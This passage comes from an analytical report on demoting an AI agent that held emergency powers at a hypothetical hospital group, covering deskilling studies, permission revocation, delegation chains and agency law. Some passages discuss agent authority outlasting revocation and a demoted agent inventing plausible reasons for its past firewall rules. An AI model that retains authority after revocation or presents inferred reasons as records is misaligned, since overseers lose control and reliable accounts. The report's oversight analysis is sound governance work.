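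Lambiotte also found that the outcome depends on who holds the remaining skill. Two populations can both have 70% AI users and an average skill of 0.6, yet the one whose non-users are skilled returns to unaided work, while the one whose skill is mostly among AI users becomes fully dependent. In a group of 100 with 70 AI users, it takes about 35 extra experts among the users to make up for losing 12 among the non-users. A non-user's skill therefore counts about three times as much, because non-users' results persuade others to switch, while an AI user's skill keeps eroding until they return to unaided work. The ratio ranges from about 2.5 when erosion is slow to 5 when it is fast. In the hospital group, two people who still issue credentials every day would count for about as much as six who used to.

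### What changes when managers give orders

Lambiotte's model is uncalibrated and assumes that people are identical, mix freely and never leave. It also assumes that expertise adds nothing to AI-assisted work. In one version that relaxed this last assumption, the range of *b* in which a group could get stuck shrank from 0.24 to as little as 0.05. Crowding can also narrow or eliminate the range. The four-month figure is therefore not a sound basis for setting the length of an emergency grant.

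The assumption about imitation is the most doubtful one for an elevated agent. At the hospital group, the chief information officer signed an order and the work moved to the agent that weekend. Staff didn't gradually adopt it by watching each other. Hila treats institutional norms and the signals people pick up from those around them as separate processes, and the difference could change Lambiotte's result in either direction.

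This paragraph is an inference from the model's equations, not one of Lambiotte's findings. An order would probably make dependence form sooner, because AI use would not have to spread first. At the usual erosion rate, an expert who stops practising on the first day falls below a skill of 0.6 in about two and a half weeks, which is within a 30-day grant. Once the emergency ends and *b* is back at 0.6, that expert does worse work alone than with AI.

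But managers can also order people back to unaided work, which nobody in the model can do. Holdouts fail because they give up after a couple of weeks. If a manager kept the whole team on unaided work, even people starting from zero would pass 0.6 in about four and a half weeks, and after about 11 weeks their better work would have made up for the early losses. So in an organisation that works by orders, skill loss alone need not lock anybody in. But the losses still come before the benefit, so the problem with short review periods applies here too.

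### Measured loss of skill

The most relevant figures on how fast professional skills erode come from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen. It was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

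The researchers compared unaided procedures in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. If it did, the loss would be alarming, because detection rates fell by a fifth in three months among experts who still did nearly half their procedures unaided. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to work through their waiting lists, performing 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully,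 and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent on the part of the examination that involves the most looking. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients seems at least as likely an explanation, since either would lower detection both with and without the software.

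In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on colonoscopy research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results "a reassuring signal". Whether doctors get worse may depend on whether they learn from the software or rely on it instead of looking for themselves.

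Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but they use simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers and some without. The researchers then took the chatbot away and gave everyone three more problems. The chatbot group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the other group. The first experiment had found a much wider gap, 57% compared with 74%, but its design was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the chatbot let weak participants pass that test.

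How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems unaided. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without the chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain the gap. If the pattern holds at work, the hospital's help desk staff are in the same position as the people who asked for answers, because the agent hands over finished credentials rather than hints.

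These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the same pay however well they did. The comparison group had also just practised 11 problems unaided, so some of the gap may reflect the chatbot users' missed practice rather than lost ability. The experiments do show that effort can drop quickly. In the first one, former chatbot users skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, though the difference in the second experiment was small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that the doctors they studied became less motivated and less focused. An organisation might restore performance faster if staff are mainly making less effort than if they have forgotten how to do the work, but neither study followed people for long enough to find out.

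### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A more direct test is to take AI away from working professionals and measure how their output changes. Italy's data protection authority unintentionally created such a test on 1 April 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Two groups of economists and management researchers used the ban to study software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

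Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. In the first two working days after the ban, less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. The study covers only four working days after the ban, to avoid the Easter holiday.

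*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for the whole ban and for weeks on either side. In Italy, productivity fell by 6.4% and developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Software takes longer than four days to design, write and test, so the longer study is probably the better guide to the whole ban. Both studies suggest that experienced developers could keep writing code without ChatGPT.

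That is good news for demotion, but it is weak evidence about an agent that has held a wide role for months. ChatGPT had existed for only four months when the ban began, so experienced developers had written code without it for nearly all their careers. They could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the chatbots Claude and Bard in Italy, or get around the block with a virtual private network. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such switching and concluded that it was unlikely to have changed their results much. The most important difference is that a developer in 2023 asked ChatGPT for a piece of code and then did the rest of the job, while an elevated agent does the whole job. Neither study indicates that any Italian firm had moved its programmers to other work because ChatGPT was doing theirs.

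### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages of AI services that people use in their daily work provide more recent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers from 2025 and 2026 and compared them with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when traders release new trading programs and what their existing programs do. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to about 67% of its usual level. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. The same accounts' other software releases barely changed.

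This looks like much heavier reliance than in Italy, though it doesn't prove that the traders had lost any skill. Traders who expected the service back by evening may sensibly have waited, and the rebound suggests that many did. A demoted agent won't be back that soon, so the hospital's staff would have more reason to do the work themselves. Wu also can't observe which traders use AI, and infers it from the drop.

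Programs already in use mostly carried on as before. The volume of two common kinds of trade stayed within a few percent of normal. A third kind, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, fell by half or more, but the timing of the fall didn't match the start and end of the outages. Wu doesn't explain it. The hospital's firewall should behave similarly after a demotion. The agent's rules will keep working, and problems will start when somebody needs to change one, so a quiet first week isn't good evidence that the network team can cope.

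Some people keep what they gain from using AI. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. The assistant made suggestions to staff who still talked to every customer, so they kept practising. A network team has much less to learn from an agent that isolates machines by itself at night.

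In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off tasks, dropped some and accepted lower standards in others. Some found it socially awkward to ask a colleague for help, and one preferred to switch from one chatbot to another. Several also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own. Six of the ten were students, and nobody measured the participants' output, so the study doesn't show how much work they lost. Even so, it suggests that a team that hasn't recovered its old capacity might get through the first days of a demotion by doing less or by going back to older tools, as Pentagon staff did with Excel when they lost Claude in 2026.

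The participants also often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, because they hadn't noticed how much it had sped them up. The hospital group could easily make the same mistake when it estimates the burden of demoting the agent. Help desk staff who are asked how long it would take to issue a night's credentials by hand may answer from their memory of the job before the attack, when they did it every day.

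## How other systems and permissions come to depend on the agent

Demoting the agent disrupts software more than people, because people can improvise. A nurse who can't get a new password from the agent will phone somebody. But the hypothetical hospital group's backup scheduler queries the agent before it opens a connection, and if the agent no longer has the authority to approve one, that night's backups don't run. Before the group can safely demote the agent, somebody has to find each dependency like this, replace it and test the replacement.

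### Software that calls the agent or reads its output

Such links often form without anyone planning them. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. Rather than redesign the role, the team grants more access than the job needs and rarely reviews it. Access also accumulates across systems. Access to email, files, tickets or a code repository may look harmless on its own, but an agent with access to all four can combine them in ways nobody approved. During a ransomware attack, teams have even less time to redesign roles.

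Whether a broken link produces an error depends on how the link works. When the backup scheduler gets no approval from the agent, it logs an error that somebody will probably notice in the morning. But suppose the agent also keeps a list of quarantined machines, which the email system checks before delivering attachments. After day 30 nobody updates the list, though the email system can still read it. A laptop infected on day 33 isn't on the list, so it keeps exchanging attachments with the rest of the hospital, and no error appears.

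Searching the agent's logs will find systems that call it every night, but not every system that depends on it. If somebody connected a quarterly test of the recovery systems to the agent during the attack, the logs won't show that link until the test runs. They also won't show a system that reads a copy of the agent's output from a shared folder.

### Changes that only the agent can explain

A firewall's configuration shows what each rule does, but not necessarily why it exists. The network team can see that the agent blocked traffic between the pharmacy and a server in radiology. Without a written reason, the team can't tell whether the server carried the ransomware or the agent guessed wrong, so it doesn't know whether the rule is safe to remove.

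People also often fail to document emergency changes, but an agent's reasoning can be even harder to recover. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) contrasts the traditional products of software engineering, which people authorise and usually keep in numbered versions, with the plans, context and memory that agents generate as they work. Agents repeatedly overwrite this material, and some of it is short-lived. The paper is about software development, but an agent that rewrites a firewall during an attack works in much the same way. Its reasons for a decision on day 4 may survive only as a line in its notes, or not at all.

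The hospital group can roughly estimate how much work this takes. Suppose the agent wrote 400 rules. If each has a clear written reason, a network engineer might need 15 minutes to check it, or 100 hours for all 400. If none does, the engineer has to watch the traffic, ask the departments concerned and try the change at a quiet time, which at two hours a rule comes to 800 hours. These figures are invented, but a large gap seems plausible, which suggests that writing a one-sentence reason for each rule when it is made would be well worth the effort.

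Demoting the agent has an advantage over removing it, because it can still answer questions. The network team should be careful with the answers. If the original reasoning is gone, the agent may infer a plausible reason from the rule, and the team could mistake this for a record of what happened. The agent may also have lost the access it needs to compare its notes with the live firewall. Letting it read the configuration but not change it would solve that problem at little risk.

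### What happens when an administrator revokes access

Permissions that the agent has passed on are easier to trace, at least inside a database. Suppose the hospital group keeps its list of approved connections in a database table. The administrator who created the table lets the agent read it and pass that right on to others. By day 8, four recipients have access:

| Day | Who grants access | Who receives it | Can the recipient pass it on? |
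|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator | Elevated agent | Yes |
| 3 | Elevated agent | Backup scheduler | No |
| 5 | Elevated agent | Scanner firm's agent | Yes |
| 8 | Scanner firm's agent | Scanner firm's diagnostic tool | No |

On day 31 the administrator tries to take back the agent's access with REVOKE, the command for this in SQL, the standard database language. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, a manual page for a widely used open-source database, describes two versions of the command. With RESTRICT, the default, the command fails because the backup scheduler and the scanner firm's agent both got their access from the elevated agent. With CASCADE, it succeeds and all four recipients lose access, including another company's tool that the administrator may never have heard of.

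RESTRICT refuses the change and leaves the agent's access as it was, while CASCADE could stop the backups and the scanner maintenance on the same night. RESTRICT is still useful, because the administrator learns from the refusal that something depends on the agent. Most of the agent's other links produce no such warning, so an administrator can usually switch off an account without learning which software was calling it.

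The idea behind CASCADE comes from IBM's research laboratory, where Griffiths and Wade wrote *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976). The paper defines revocation so that permissions end up as if the grant had never happened. If the agent had never had access, it couldn't have passed any on, so its grants to others are revoked too. The same rule deletes views, which are saved queries that people can use like tables, when whoever defined them loses access to the underlying data. If the agent had built a view of overdue backups for the ward managers, they would lose it.

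The definition covers only what is in the database. CASCADE doesn't restore the backup scheduler's settings from before the attack, so the scheduler keeps trying to read a table it can no longer open.

### Access from more than one source

A recipient can keep its access after a cascade if somebody else has also given it access. Suppose a network manager, whose own rights come from the administrator, gave the scanner firm's agent access on day 6, with the right to pass it on. When the administrator revokes the elevated agent's access with CASCADE, the backup scheduler still loses its access, but the scanner firm's agent keeps the access it got on day 6, and its diagnostic tool keeps the access it received two days later.

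The order of events matters in the method that Griffiths and Wade designed. After a revocation, the database finds the earliest remaining grant that entitles a recipient to pass access on. Call its date *m*. An onward grant that the recipient made on date *t* survives only if

$$t > m$$

Here *t* is 8 and *m* is 6, so the diagnostic tool keeps its access. If the network manager instead acts only on day 29, to prepare for the demotion, the scanner firm's agent still keeps its access, but *m* is 29 and the diagnostic tool loses the access it received on day 8.

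Without dates, two recipients could keep their access by each relying on a grant from the other. If the scanner firm's agent had granted access back to the elevated agent on day 9, each would appear to have a source for its access, although neither could trace it back to the administrator. The date rule removes the access of both agents.

The 1976 system also mishandles repeated grants by keeping only the earlier date, which could mislead a careful administrator. If the scanner firm's agent renews the diagnostic tool's access on day 30, the system ignores the renewal, and the cascade on day 31 still cuts the tool off. Storing every grant with its own date avoids this.

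### Moving permissions to a new source

The administrator can revoke the elevated agent's access without breaking the systems that depend on it. The simplest way is to grant access directly to the backup scheduler and the scanner firm's agent, have the firm renew its tool's access, and only then revoke the elevated agent's access with CASCADE. This works provided the database recognises the new grants.

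Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, proposed a command that does this in one step. In their example, a promoted employee no longer needs some old permissions, but a cascade would also delete every permission the employee had given to colleagues, and somebody would have to reissue them. Under "noncascading" revocation, the database instead restates those permissions as if the revoker had granted them. In the hospital's case, the elevated agent would lose its access, the administrator would become the source of the grants from days 3 and 5, and the diagnostic tool would be unaffected.

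This makes demotion much less disruptive, but the administrator is now responsible for decisions the agent made. Bertino and colleagues suggest telling the administrator which permissions were transferred, or keeping a log of who first issued them. Neither shows whether a permission is still justified. Reviewing the grants in this example would take minutes, but reviewing a month of emergency grants could take weeks. If the group skips the review, the agent's emergency decisions become permanent even though it has left the role.

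The same paper proposes suspending access with a "negative authorization", which blocks a user's permission without deleting it. The permissions that the user has already passed on keep working. The hospital group could use something like this to try a demotion for a few hours and reverse it if there were problems. The trial would reveal any work that the agent still does with its own access, but it wouldn't test what happens when the permissions it has granted to others disappear.

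The right kind of revocation depends on why the group is demoting the agent. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations into eight schemes by whether they spread to people further down the chain, whether they override grants from other sources, and whether they block future grants. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, summarise this work and explain that it makes sense to keep the permissions an employee issued before moving to another post, but to delete those issued by someone who abused their rights. An agent whose emergency has simply ended is like the employee who moves. If an attacker has taken over the agent, the group should probably use a full cascade and accept the disruption.

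Cramer and Casini show that when revocation overrides other sources, as in one of the 2001 schemes, someone with valid access from the owner can lose it because a colleague granted it again before losing their own rights. A laboratory supplier that had used the hospital's systems for years could lose its access this way if the elevated agent had renewed it as a precaution during the attack.

Griffiths and Wade had already suggested a more selective approach, in which people can label a grant. When they revoke that grant, every onward grant with the same label is revoked too, even if the person who passed it on still has access from another source. If the hospital group labelled each permission it issued to deal with the attack, and required the agent to do the same, it could later separate the emergency permissions from the ordinary ones.

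### Chains of agents across organisations

A database can handle all this because it keeps a single record of who granted what, but an elevated agent's grants are likely to be spread over cloud services, supplier portals and other organisations' agents. Many online services use OAuth, a standard under which one system issues another a token that lets it act on somebody's behalf. The standard way to revoke these tokens, which dates from 2013, cancels them one at a time. Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, point out that revoking one agent's token this way leaves the tokens of the agents below it valid.

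They propose letting an administrator name an agent and choose how far down the chain the revocation goes. The administrator could also suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions, which is close to what a demotion requires. However, the proposal was an individual draft with an empty security section, and it was due to expire in October 2026.

An OAuth extension lets a token list the agents in a delegation chain, in a field called "act". According to the draft *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026), the field doesn't record the limits that applied at each step. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, adds that the field is only informational. The hospital group might therefore learn from a token that the diagnostic tool got its access through the elevated agent, but not what the agent had allowed the tool to do.

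According to *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), no existing standard can cancel a whole tree of delegated permissions within a second. Sweeney proposes a central server that keeps the real credentials and gives agents tokens lasting an hour at most. By July 2026, several dozen other drafts dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation. The group that maintains OAuth had formally added agents acting for users to its remit in June. But none of this work has yet produced anything that the hospital group could expect all its suppliers to support.

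Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, have worked out which agents ought to lose access in such a chain. They draw every agent as a point and every delegation as an arrow. If *G* is the whole network and an organisation withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents that had a path of arrows from an original source of authority before the withdrawal but have none afterwards. In the hospital's network, removing the administrator's grant to the elevated agent disconnects all four recipients. If the network manager has separately authorised the scanner firm's agent, only the elevated agent and the backup scheduler lose access. Unlike the 1976 rule, this rule does not depend on when the grants were made.

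Liu and colleagues then compared simpler methods with this target by simulating 1,960 withdrawals in small agent workflows. A cascade that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation cut off a shared agent in all 320 cases where the agent still had authority from another source. A cascade that stops at the organisation's own boundary left an outside agent with access in all 880 cases where that agent should have lost it. At the hospital group, this second method would leave the scanner firm's diagnostic tool with its access. The researchers designed most of the workflows for the test, so the results show how these methods fail but don't measure how often real organisations would run into the problem.

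Ending a whole emergency role creates another difficulty because the group withdraws many permissions at once. Suppose the scanner firm's agent has access from both the elevated agent and the network manager, and the group wants to end both grants. Software that considers each grant separately will leave the agent's access in place because the other grant still supports it. Liu and colleagues found that, in random networks, checking grants separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Removing all the grants first and then working out who still has access avoids this error.

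Some designs make permissions lapse unless something renews them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one in which an agent's credential depends on regular proof that the agent above it is still running. This is a good way to contain an attacker. But if the hospital group revoked the elevated agent's credentials without first moving its dependents to another source, they would all lose access at about the same time, much as they would under CASCADE.

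A demoted agent is still running and has a valid credential for its old role. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a similar situation, in which an agent's own credential is valid but the standing of an agent above it has deteriorated, and argues that the rules must specify whether the lower agent's authority should shrink too. The hospital group would need to decide in advance whether the scanner firm's agent keeps its access when the elevated agent goes back to drafting tickets.

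### Jobs that are already under way

Even if the group revokes every credential correctly, the agent's emergency work may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists ways authority can outlast the process that used it, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that the agent created for others. In the paper's example, an administrator cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the program has stopped, but a message the program had already queued then causes another system to complete a reservation.

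Suppose that on day 20 the hospital's agent scheduled a nightly job that isolates any machine with an outdated virus scanner. If the job runs under its own credential rather than the agent's, it will keep running after the agent is demoted. On day 40 it might cut off a ward's computers, and the network team would not know why.

Zhu and Wang tested several ways of stopping such a job. Cancelling the task didn't stop it, and neither did blocking new permissions. The job failed only when the system that would carry it out also refused requests made under the old authority. The tests were small, with 17 expected outcomes. The hospital group would need cooperation from the operators of each system that accepts the agent's requests, including its suppliers. If a supplier can't confirm what is still pending, the method reports the outcome as "indeterminate" rather than assuming that the role has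 ended.

### Security software in the Windows kernel

Security software is a well-known example of a system whose privileges are hard to narrow. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single fault can crash the whole computer. Security firms want kernel access because it lets them see almost everything a computer does and makes their products harder for attackers to switch off.

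Most customers stayed. CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate of about 97% for the quarter that ended in October 2024, meaning it had lost only about 3% of its subscription revenue to departing customers. Switching costs may explain part of this, but it isn't clear how much. Customers may have liked the product, many contracts hadn't yet come up for renewal, and CrowdStrike offered extra products and longer subscriptions to people who stayed. Leaving would also have replaced the software without necessarily demoting it, since a competitor's product might run in the kernel too.

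Demotion would mean running security products outside the kernel, which an individual customer can't arrange. Microsoft first has to build other ways for the products to get the information they need, and the security firms then have to rebuild their products around them. In June 2025, almost a year after the crash, Microsoft announced that selected firms would get a private preview of such a system the following month. Falcon had had kernel access for years, so a 30-day emergency grant should be much easier to undo. The hospital group would still have to follow the same order and give the backup scheduler another way to get approval before taking away the agent's authority.

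### Does AI make it cheap to switch?

AI agents are good at much of this work. An agent could search the hospital's code for every call to the elevated agent, write replacements, draft an explanation for each firewall rule and test everything on a copy of the network. If that took a weekend, the effort of demoting the elevated agent might hardly matter.

This objection is serious because cheaper programming would lower a large part of the cost of switching, though not every part. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, considers the related claim that companies will use AI to build the business software they now buy. Investors took that claim seriously enough that an index of software shares fell by about a quarter in early 2026. Klotz agrees that AI can make development much cheaper, but development is usually the smaller part of the lifetime cost. Common estimates put the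 share for running, maintaining and eventually retiring software at 60% to 80%. Klotz therefore expects companies to keep buying most regulated and mission-critical systems. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of actual migrations.

According to the paper, suppliers may also use AI to fit their products more closely to each customer's work, which makes leaving harder, and a company that builds its own software with AI comes to depend on outside AI providers. Both points apply to demotion. The hospital group makes demotion easier if it uses an agent to write a short script that approves backups, and the network team can read and maintain the script. If the group instead needs another agent to approve the backups every night, it has replaced the elevated agent but still depends on an agent in that role.

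Even when the programming is free, other work remains, such as recertification. Suppose the hospital group's rules require a clinical safety officer to approve any change in how the drug charts connect to the network. An agent can prepare the paperwork in minutes, but the officer still has to read it and may want to see the new connection work on a real ward before signing.

The need to coordinate with other organisations also makes the agent harder to demote. When the hospital changes how it approves connections, the scanner firm has to change its own systems, and it may allow such changes only once a month. Somebody also has to honour or renegotiate the access times that the elevated agent agreed. Agents on both sides could settle the technical details quickly, but each organisation still has to decide whether to accept the result. In 2026 the Pentagon faced this kind of work on a far larger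 scale, with the workflows in its Maven targeting system that relied on Claude.

Trust may be the hardest part to speed up. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is rapidly lowering the cost of doing work, but human time limits how far the cost of checking it can fall. If an agent explains all 400 firewall rules in an hour and an engineer spends ten minutes on each explanation, the checking takes about 67 hours, still far less than the 800 hours the team might need without help. A second AI could check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots.

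The argument is theoretical, and it probably applies more to some tasks than to others. The network team can replay a month of recorded traffic through the new firewall and count the connections that fail, which takes very little human time. Replaying traffic is less useful for testing a rule the agent wrote to stop an attack that hasn't come back, because the recorded traffic contains nothing for the rule to block.

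In the earlier hospital group example, each month the agent spends in the role adds $100,000 to the cost of demotion. If $60,000 of this is technical labour that AI can do for a tenth of the price, the cost grows by $46,000 a month, and demotion pays until about month 13.5 instead of month 6.2. Making the technical labour free would add only two more months, because the other $40,000 would still accumulate every month.

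## What happens to the commitments the agent made

Even if the technical labour were free, the hospital group would still have to deal with the agent's promises to other people. If the agent agreed to something on day 20, while it had permission to, the group still owes it on day 31. CASCADE removes dependent database permissions, but revoking the agent's powers doesn't cancel its promises. Revocation only prevents new commitments, and it sometimes fails to do so.

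What the group can do about a commitment depends on its kind. Some commitments are completed acts, such as paying for emergency software licences or sending a supplier copies of the network logs. The group can ask for a refund or ask the supplier to delete the logs, but the payment and the disclosure have still happened. With a continuing contract, such as a year's rental of a backup service, a new bill arrives every month until somebody ends it. An informal assurance may not be a contract at all, though a patient or supplier may have changed their plans because of it. Arrangements with another organisation's agent can be the hardest to find, because the people on both sides may not know about them.

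### When one person's promise binds an organisation

Lawyers have worked out rules for commitments made by people who act on behalf of others. American courts often follow the summary in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The rules are easiest to follow if we first imagine a human network manager in the hospital group's emergency role.

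On day 2 the chief information officer tells the laboratory supplier in writing that the manager is handling all connections to the hospitals. On day 20 the manager promises the supplier 90 days of network access. The manager has *actual authority* to do this. Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, people have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the organisation has communicated to them, that it wants them to act as they do. Because the test applies at the time of the act, the promise runs until day 110, although the manager's emergency role ends on day 30.

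Suppose that on day 34 the manager, back in the old job, agrees to extend the supplier's access by another 60 days. The manager no longer has actual authority, but the supplier still has the letter from day 2, and nobody has told it about the change. It can rely on *apparent authority*, which exists when an outsider reasonably believes that somebody may act for an organisation and can trace that belief to something the organisation itself communicated. Under § 3.11, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The extension therefore probably binds the hospital group.

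One sentence to the supplier, either in the original letter or in an email on day 30, would have prevented this. Knowing whom to tell is harder. The group needs a list of everyone the manager dealt with, including firms that nobody else in the group has heard of.

The backup service is less clear, because the emergency grant covers talks with suppliers about their connections and doesn't mention renting anything. The online casebook *Agency Law* quotes a rule that actual authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the organisation's objectives. A month of outside storage during a ransomware attack probably qualifies, but a 12-month contract may not. The storage firm can't easily claim apparent authority either if it only ever heard from the manager. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, apparent authority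 can never arise solely from the supposed agent's acts.

The group could still lose this defence through carelessness. Under § 2.05, if an organisation knows others may rely on a deal made in its name and takes no reasonable steps to correct them, it can be liable to somebody who justifiably acts on the deal and loses money. If the accounts department pays the first storage invoice without comment, the group will find it much harder to argue later that nobody approved the contract.

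### Why an AI agent's promises count

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which one agrees to act on the other's behalf and under the other's control, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. *Artificial acceptance*, an article by the UK law firm Cripps, suggests that an AI system is better understood as an instrument through which its user acts, since the system has no legal identity.

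Demoting the agent doesn't free the hospital group from the promises the agent made. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) has covered contracts made by software since 1999, and the law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other, or with a person, even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The section removes only the objection that no individual was aware of or reviewed the agents' actions, and ordinary contract law still determines the contract's terms and what happens if somebody made a mistake.

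In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The published text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat automated systems as tools with no independent will. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent this. Under the optional article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

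Treating the agent as a tool could leave the hospital group worse off than if a human manager had rented the backup storage. With a manager, the group could argue that the contract exceeded the manager's authority and that it had never led the storage firm to believe otherwise. With an AI agent, the firm can reply that the group was using the software and the software placed the order. Article 8 would help the group only if the order was strange enough for the firm to notice, and an order for a year of storage isn't. The group might answer that it used the agent to manage connections, not to rent services, so it wasn't using the system "for that purpose". It could make the same argument about a promise the agent made after its demotion. UNCITRAL's guide lists who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited among the factors that may matter, so the result would depend on the facts.

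The comparison with a manager also fails when the group wants its money back. Under § 8.09 of the Restatement, a human agent has a duty to stay within their actual authority, and an employer can discipline or sue one who doesn't. Software has no such duty and no money. The group may have a claim against the agent's developer, but the Model Law leaves that to other law. Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts, but left the matter to judges.

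### Court rulings and statutes in 2025 and 2026

Recent American law also treats AI as a tool, though mostly in disputes about other issues. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had accused Perplexity of breaking a federal anti-hacking law. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, because the assistant is a tool and it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's site. It limited the ruling to a design in which the user's own browser contacts Amazon, and wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". An elevated agent that contacts suppliers from its developer's servers might be treated differently, and the case wasn't about who owes what under a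 contract.

Legislatures have mainly ruled out certain defenses. Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or whether the harm was foreseeable. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

Several states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood altogether. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Such laws would prevent the hospital group from claiming that the agent, as a separate party, owes the supplier its 90 days. But AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that these laws leave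 open whether AI is legally a product, a service, a platform or something different.

Businesses can fill some of these gaps in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could use, though the European Law Institute had not yet adopted them when they were circulated in May 2026. But an organisation in the middle of a ransomware attack is unlikely to have such terms in place with every supplier.

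### Promises that people rely on without a contract

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), suggests what might happen with an informal assurance. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

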